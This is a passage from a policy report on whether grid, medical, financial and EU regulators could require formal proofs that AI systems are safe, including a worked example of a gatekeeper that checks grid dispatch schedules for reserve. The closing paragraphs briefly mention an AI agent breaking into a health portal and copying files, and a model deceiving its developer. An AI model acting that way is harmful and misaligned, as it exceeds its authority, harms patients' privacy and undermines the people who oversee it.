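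| EU finance | National and EU supervisors enforce the Digital Operational Resilience Act | Nothing specific to AI, but computer systems must withstand failures and attacks | Security tests, contracts, incident reports |

### Electricity and water

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) its power over grid reliability. According to FERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops reliability standards, FERC reviews and approves them, and either body can enforce them. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

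The cybersecurity standards sort equipment by the harm its loss could do, much as aviation does with software. But FERC noted in September 2025 that most of the systems they cover are in the low-impact tier, which has fewer requirements. Georgoulis's *CIP Roadmap* reports that NERC's January 2026 review of the standards found the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, including many of the smaller solar, wind and battery plants. A rule that required proofs only in the top tier would therefore miss equipment that could cause a blackout if enough of it failed together.

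These standards also assume that software changes fairly slowly. *AI in the Control Room*, by the training company HSI, points out that they weren't written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind. A large control centre has to test and record changes to its critical software, so weekly updates to a supplier's model would create new compliance work each time.

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, has deliberately avoided detailed rules. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), the second edition of its guidance, argues that prescriptive rules would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. Ofgem thinks AI can't be fully tested, and that much of a system's reliability will have to come from whatever surrounds the AI. For AI that controls physical equipment, it suggests guardrails that keep the equipment in a safe state.

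This is much like a gatekeeper, except that nobody has to prove that the guardrail works. Ofgem's case against prescriptive rules is also weaker for a guardrail than for the AI behind it. A regulator could write a rule like "never send a command that would overload this line" without predicting the next ten years of AI research, because the line's limit doesn't depend on which model sends the command.

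Ofgem has not yet decided what evidence of AI safety it wants. In June 2026 it asked companies how they show that their AI is safe, and what level of rigour is appropriate for safety-critical uses. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026) lists possible methods, including stress tests, red teaming and independent audits. The list doesn't include formal proof, but it isn't meant to be complete. Ofgem also acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of AI assurance.

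The most cautious advice comes from nine security agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation. They also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no persistent connection into the network.

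An operator who followed all this would have most of the simplex architecture that protected the reservoir. But the advice is voluntary, and the agencies ask for tests rather than proofs. They also say that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computers.

WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed this advice on to water utilities, which have few binding rules about computers. A 2018 US law requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to automated equipment, and certify to the EPA that they have done so. In March 2023 the EPA also told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections. Three states and two water industry groups sued, a court suspended the policy, and the EPA withdrew it that October. Since the EPA couldn't keep even this inspection requirement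 in place, it would probably need a new law to require verified AI.

### Medicine

The FDA can block a product before anyone uses it, which FERC and Ofgem generally can't do with software. It can also set special controls, which are requirements for a whole type of device. When the FDA authorises a new type of moderate-risk device, it can write the special controls that later devices of that type must meet.

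This gives medicine an unusually direct route from a first product to a general rule. In 2019, for example, the FDA created a category for software that automatically adjusts the insulin from a compatible pump, after reviewing one company's product. If a company now submitted a new type of AI-controlled infusion pump with a proof that it can never exceed a set dose per hour, the FDA could make such a proof a special control. Competitors would then have to supply one too.

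A competitor would have a good legal reply, though, because the FDA must ask for the least burdensome evidence that will settle the question. If ordinary tests gave enough assurance about the dose limit, the FDA would struggle to justify requiring a proof. It would need evidence that tests had missed dangerous faults. Infusion pumps may be one of the few cases where this evidence exists. The FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with them between 2005 and 2009, some involving software faults, and has since recommended that manufacturers submit a structured safety argument.

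Updates are a problem for any such requirement, and the FDA is ahead of the other regulators in handling them. Its predetermined change control plans let manufacturers get approval for changes in advance. Each plan describes the changes, explains how they will be made and tested, and assesses their benefits and risks. The maker of a fracture detector might plan to retrain it every year on new scans, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a fixed set of test images. The maker could then release any passing version without a new application, but it couldn't use the plan to start detecting tumours.

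A proof would fit easily into such a plan. The manufacturer could replace the AI that chooses the insulin dose as often as it liked, provided the checked limit on the dose stayed the same. Nobody can write the specification for the fracture detector, so the plan would still have to rely on test images there.

Neither of the FDA's main changes in 2026 moved towards requiring proofs. In January it relaxed its guidance on software that advises doctors, and it now generally tolerates software that recommends a single option if only one makes clinical sense. A quality regulation that took effect in February aligns American rules for manufacturers with the international standard. It covers how they design and check their products, but doesn't prescribe formal methods.

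### Finance

American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The 2011 version had shaped how banks check everything from credit scores to trading models. In *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve and two other agencies ask banks to examine whether a model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

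The new guidance is weaker than a rule because banks won't face criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The agencies plan to ask for information about both. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that until then, bankers must work out many of the answers for themselves.

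The guidance covers neither the bank's AI agent, which makes payments, nor the simple program that enforces the agent's daily limit. It excludes AI agents, although the agent is the part most likely to make a mistake. The program would be the easiest part to verify, but it doesn't meet the definition of a model because it follows fixed rules and involves no statistical or financial theory.

Stock market rules come closer to requiring a gatekeeper. Since 2011, American brokers with direct access to an exchange have needed automatic controls that block orders above preset financial limits. Knight Capital paid $12 million in the first case under this rule, after its 2012 trading disaster. But a broker needs only a yearly review and a certificate from its chief executive to show that its controls work. A proof that the controls block every order above the limits would be stronger evidence, and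 probably not very expensive, because the program can be small.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms to manage risks from their computer systems, report serious incidents and plan how they would stop using an important supplier. Firms must also test their systems, and the largest generally have to let professional testers try to break in at least once every three years. The act's list of suitable tests includes reviews of source code "where feasible" but not formal proofs.

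DORA also applies directly to some suppliers. In November 2025, EU authorities published their first list of critical providers, which named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In 2026 these companies had their first full year of EU oversight. The authorities can inspect them and fine those that don't cooperate, but can only make recommendations about how they manage their risks. If a provider ignores the recommendations, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it.

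### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets binding duties for AI in many sectors. It treats AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk. AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices are also high-risk.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events and allow human oversight. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity. The operator that uses it has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system, and keeping its logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

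None of these duties requires a proof, though a provider could offer one as evidence of robustness. For infrastructure, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, so nobody outside the company would necessarily check the proof before the system went into use. Many medical devices need approval from an outside assessor called a notified body.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system counts as a safety component. The act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment but "are not necessary in order for the system to function", such as a water pressure monitor. An AI that only chooses which power stations to run might not fit that description, since its main job is to operate the grid. But the act's formal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers health or property, and the AI might qualify on that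 basis because a bad schedule could cause a blackout.

These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. They will now apply to infrastructure and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a utility that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to buy early.

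The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow an official European standard are presumed to meet the corresponding part of the act, so what counts as "appropriate" robustness in practice will largely depend on the standards. The European Commission had wanted them by April 2025. The first draft, on quality management, didn't go out for public comment until that October, and the standards bodies hoped at the time to publish the main set by the end of 2026.

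A standard could make proofs one accepted way to show robustness without requiring them. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, already covers the use of formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It addresses the kind of question in the verification contest, but not how to show that a power grid is safe.

### How a proof requirement could come about

FERC can order NERC to develop a standard on a particular subject, but the process can take years. In July 2016, FERC ordered NERC to submit a standard on security risks from suppliers within one year, according to Troutman Energy Report. NERC met the deadline, but the standard became enforceable only in October 2020. Revising standards to allow a technology can take even longer. NERC began rewriting its cybersecurity standards in 2016, partly so that utilities could run several virtual computers on one machine, which was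 already routine elsewhere. PolicyRisk's *Virtual Power Grids Approved* (2026) reports that FERC approved the 11 revised standards in March 2026.

A serious incident can speed up regulation. After data centres suddenly disconnected in Virginia in July 2024, NERC issued an alert in September 2025 and posted a preliminary guideline that November. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026) explains that the final guideline, from May 2026, was voluntary. But it was also addressed to data centre owners who weren't yet registered with NERC. By July FERC had ordered binding rules. NERC committed to file a draft of the first by the end of 2026, about two and a half years after the near miss, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Directs NERC to Submit Rules Addressing Risks* (2026).

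Besides legal authority, regulators need a standard that lets an auditor tell whether a company has complied. "The AI must be provably safe" would be useless as a standard. NERC's rules on solar storms, which can send damaging currents through transformers, are a much better precedent. They define a storm of a severity expected about once in 100 years. Utilities must calculate what this storm would do to their part of the grid, assess any large transformer that would carry more than a set current, and make a plan if the grid would fail.

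The regulator can check this calculation against an official world model, so it doesn't have to wait for a storm to learn whether the utility has complied. The precedent also shows that a world model can be contested. When FERC approved the standard in 2016, it ordered NERC to revise the storm's definition, because averaging measurements over a wide area might have hidden stronger local effects. A proof standard for AI would need a similar official list of disturbances, and engineers would argue about it for years.

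Regulators will also want to see a working product first. If FERC demanded a proof that no supplier could provide, utilities would either ignore AI or spend years in court. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* describes a planned 12-month pilot in which companies would try out AI in a test environment. They could run a verified controller there beside an unverified one, which would partly replace the comparison that ARIA cancelled, although the test couldn't show whether a utility would pay for the better controller.

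Somebody qualified must judge the specification and the world model, because a proof-checker can't. Europe's medical device rules show the risk of moving too fast. The EU applied stricter rules from 2021, but had too few notified bodies (the organizations that certify devices) to assess all the products, so in 2023 it postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to avoid device shortages.

Cost is easiest to handle in electricity, because federal law lets utilities recover from customers what they prudently spend on meeting reliability standards. FERC confirmed this for the solar storm standard, including the cost of monitoring equipment. If a $4 million proof covered a grid with 10 million customers, each would pay 40 cents. Hospitals have a harder time recovering costs, because government insurance often pays a fixed amount per treatment and doesn't automatically pay more when a pump becomes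 more expensive. Banks can raise fees, but they risk losing customers to foreign competitors.

Electricity therefore looks like the best candidate for the first verified AI mandate, followed by medicine, where regulators can impose special controls. Bank regulators have broad powers, but their 2026 guidance suggests they have little interest in using them on AI.

### A grid operator wants an AI dispatch tool

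Suppose a grid operator in the American Midwest wants AI to propose which power stations should run and how much each should produce. The control system would carry out these schedules automatically unless somebody objected. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, already describes machine learning as a way to support its staff's decisions, but the Midwestern plan would give AI a larger role.

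Nobody approves the AI tools that grid operators use. NERC certifies the organisations that run grids and the people in their control rooms, but not their software. A major change to the control system could trigger a review of an organisation's certification, but the review would assess whether the organisation could still do its job, not how the AI worked.

The cybersecurity standards would still apply. A large control centre is in the high-impact tier, so the operator would have to restrict access to the tool and test each update before installing it. These requirements would make a model hosted in someone else's cloud awkward to use.

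The tool also has to fit the electricity market. American grid operators calculate the price of electricity at each location as part of finding the cheapest safe schedule. If an AI replaced that calculation, the operator would have no obvious way to set prices, and would need FERC's approval to change its tariff, the official rulebook for its customers. So the operator would probably let the AI choose which power stations to turn on, and use conventional software to set each station's final output.

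So the operator could install the tool without a proof if it kept good records, and FERC might never examine the AI itself. Now suppose that FERC does demand a proof, beginning with one requirement. NERC already makes grid operators prepare for the sudden loss of their largest source of power and recover from it within 15 minutes. The gatekeeper must reject any schedule that doesn't leave enough reserve to do this. Suppose the AI proposes this schedule for a miniature grid that needs 1,000 MW:

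| Power station | Output (MW) | Maximum (MW) | Extra power available within 15 minutes (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| B | 300 | 500 | 75 |
| C | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| D | 100 | 200 | 100 |

If A fails, the other three stations have 500 MW of unused capacity between them, but B can increase its output by only 5 MW a minute. Within 15 minutes, the three can therefore add 75 + 200 + 100 = 375 MW. The grid would be 25 MW short, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule. If the AI moves 25 MW from A to B, the largest possible loss falls to 375 MW. The other stations can still add exactly that much, because B is limited by how fast it can increase its output, not by its spare capacity.

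In general, the gatekeeper accepts a schedule only if, for every station j,

(sum of rᵢ over all the other stations) ≥ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the output of station j, and rᵢ is the smaller of station i's unused capacity and what it can add in 15 minutes. A grid with 500 stations needs only 500 of these comparisons. Engineers could prove that the program makes them correctly and that no schedule can bypass it. The conventional schedule that replaces a rejected one would have to pass the same check.

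An auditor could examine this proof quickly, but it would be harder to confirm that B can add 5 MW a minute. A plant owner who gets paid for reserve has a reason to exaggerate, and in Spain many plants had settings that differed from the official requirements. FERC would therefore have to require surprise tests of the power stations along with the proof. The check also doesn't cover whether the lines could carry the extra power, so a full standard would need further conditions for lines and voltage.

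This rule would be useful, but it would not require the operator to change its AI. The schedules could come from a frontier system, a small neural network or an employee using a spreadsheet, as long as each one went through the gatekeeper.

### Arguments against a mandate

Critics can reasonably doubt that regulators have the expertise. *A review of Ofgem*, the UK government's summary of responses to a public consultation, reports a common complaint that Ofgem's unclear remit left gaps in areas such as cybersecurity. Regulators also compete for AI specialists with companies that pay far more. But a proof shifts much of the work towards questions that energy regulators understand. An Ofgem engineer may have no idea how a neural network chose a schedule, but can judge whether 15 minutes of reserve is enough. Checking a proof about the gatekeeper would arguably take less knowledge of AI than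 testing the network.

The objection that strict rules keep better technology out is stronger. It took ten years for virtual computers to be included in the cybersecurity standards, which suggests that a badly written AI standard could hold utilities back for a long time. Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, told the American Public Power Association that the grid is changing faster than the standards can. If a mandate delayed an AI that would have prevented blackouts, people could die as a result.

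A regulator could reduce this danger by letting operators earn permissions with the proof. For example, it could let a grid operator hold 5% less reserve if a verified gatekeeper checked every schedule, and leave the rules unchanged for everyone else. Nobody would lose access to AI they already use, and the operator would have a financial reason to get the proof. The drawback, as with the reservoir, is that the operator would be running closer to the limit.

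Clear requirements might even help adoption. *AI in energy*, a response to Ofgem by the consultancy Frontier Economics, argues that companies may hold back worthwhile investments if they don't know how Ofgem will judge them. According to Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), participants at an Ofgem workshop agreed that AI brings benefits only after companies have demonstrated that it is safe and secure. Neither source recommends proofs, and Frontier Economics advises energy companies, so it has an interest in more guidance. But a company may prefer a demanding requirement that it can plan for to a vague one.

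Companies could also escape a mandate by calling their AI advisory, and current rules give them a reason to. The EU AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare for a human decision or don't materially influence it. American law excludes some software from medical device rules if a doctor can independently review the reasons for its recommendations. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants at a later workshop also favoured using AI to inform decisions while people stay accountable.

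A regulator can close most of this loophole by applying the requirement to commands instead of to the AI. If every order to a power station has to pass the gatekeeper, the order is checked whether an AI sent it or an operator copied it from a screen. A limit on a pump works the same way. This remedy doesn't work for a radiologist's diagnosis, which no program can check, so medical regulators would still have to decide case by case when an AI's advice counts as a decision.

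A certificate can also create false confidence. Ofgem warns that an organisation's trust in an AI may change over time, and a government-approved proof would presumably increase it. Managers might stop testing the stations' reserves because the schedule is "verified". The certificate should therefore state its assumptions on the front page and expire when one of them changes. In the dispatch example, it could lapse if a station failed a surprise test, and the operator would have to hold extra reserve until someone corrected the model. This seems better than an approval that stays valid for years, but it won't help if nobody thinks to test the assumption that turns out to be wrong.

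Different national rules are a smaller problem for utilities than for most industries, because an electricity company in Ohio can't move its grid to a country with weaker rules. But its suppliers sell internationally and might not prepare a separate proof for every country. Medical regulators have partly solved a similar problem. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can use a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, although each still decides which devices to allow. Countries could likewise share a format for proofs and a list of trusted proof-checkers while setting their own voltage limits. Banks would be harder to regulate, since they can move trading to another financial centre.

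### How far the rule reaches

When FERC ordered the standard on suppliers in 2016, it specified that the standard should impose duties only on the companies under its authority, such as utilities, and not directly on suppliers. A proof requirement for the grid would probably work the same way. A utility could refuse to buy an AI product without a proof, and the supplier might then produce one for the version it sold to utilities, but it could keep selling an unverified version to everyone else.

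If grid operators provided 0.1% of a frontier developer's revenue, the developer would stop selling to them rather than change how it trained its main model to meet their requirements. Grid operators are far more likely to get a gatekeeper around the model, which the developer might not have to build.

The new rules for data centres will apply to sites where companies train frontier systems. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reproduces NERC's definition of a "computational load site", which includes sites used for "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery". But the rules cover a data centre because of the electricity it uses. FERC could require it to stay connected during a dip in voltage, and might even ask for a proof that its backup equipment would do so. Neither requirement would affect what the model inside was learning to do, such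 as hacking into hospitals' computers.

Other laws do bind the developers themselves:

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models offered in the EU | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
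| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, with most incident reports due within 72 hours |

The European duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three require much weaker evidence than proof, and in California a developer largely writes its own safety framework. But they cover a model's general dangers wherever people use it, and California's law also covers models that the developer has not released.

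That matters for incidents like the Medicare breach, which a sector rule would not have covered. Even a law on developers may not cover such a breach. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a health portal and copied files might not have met either condition.
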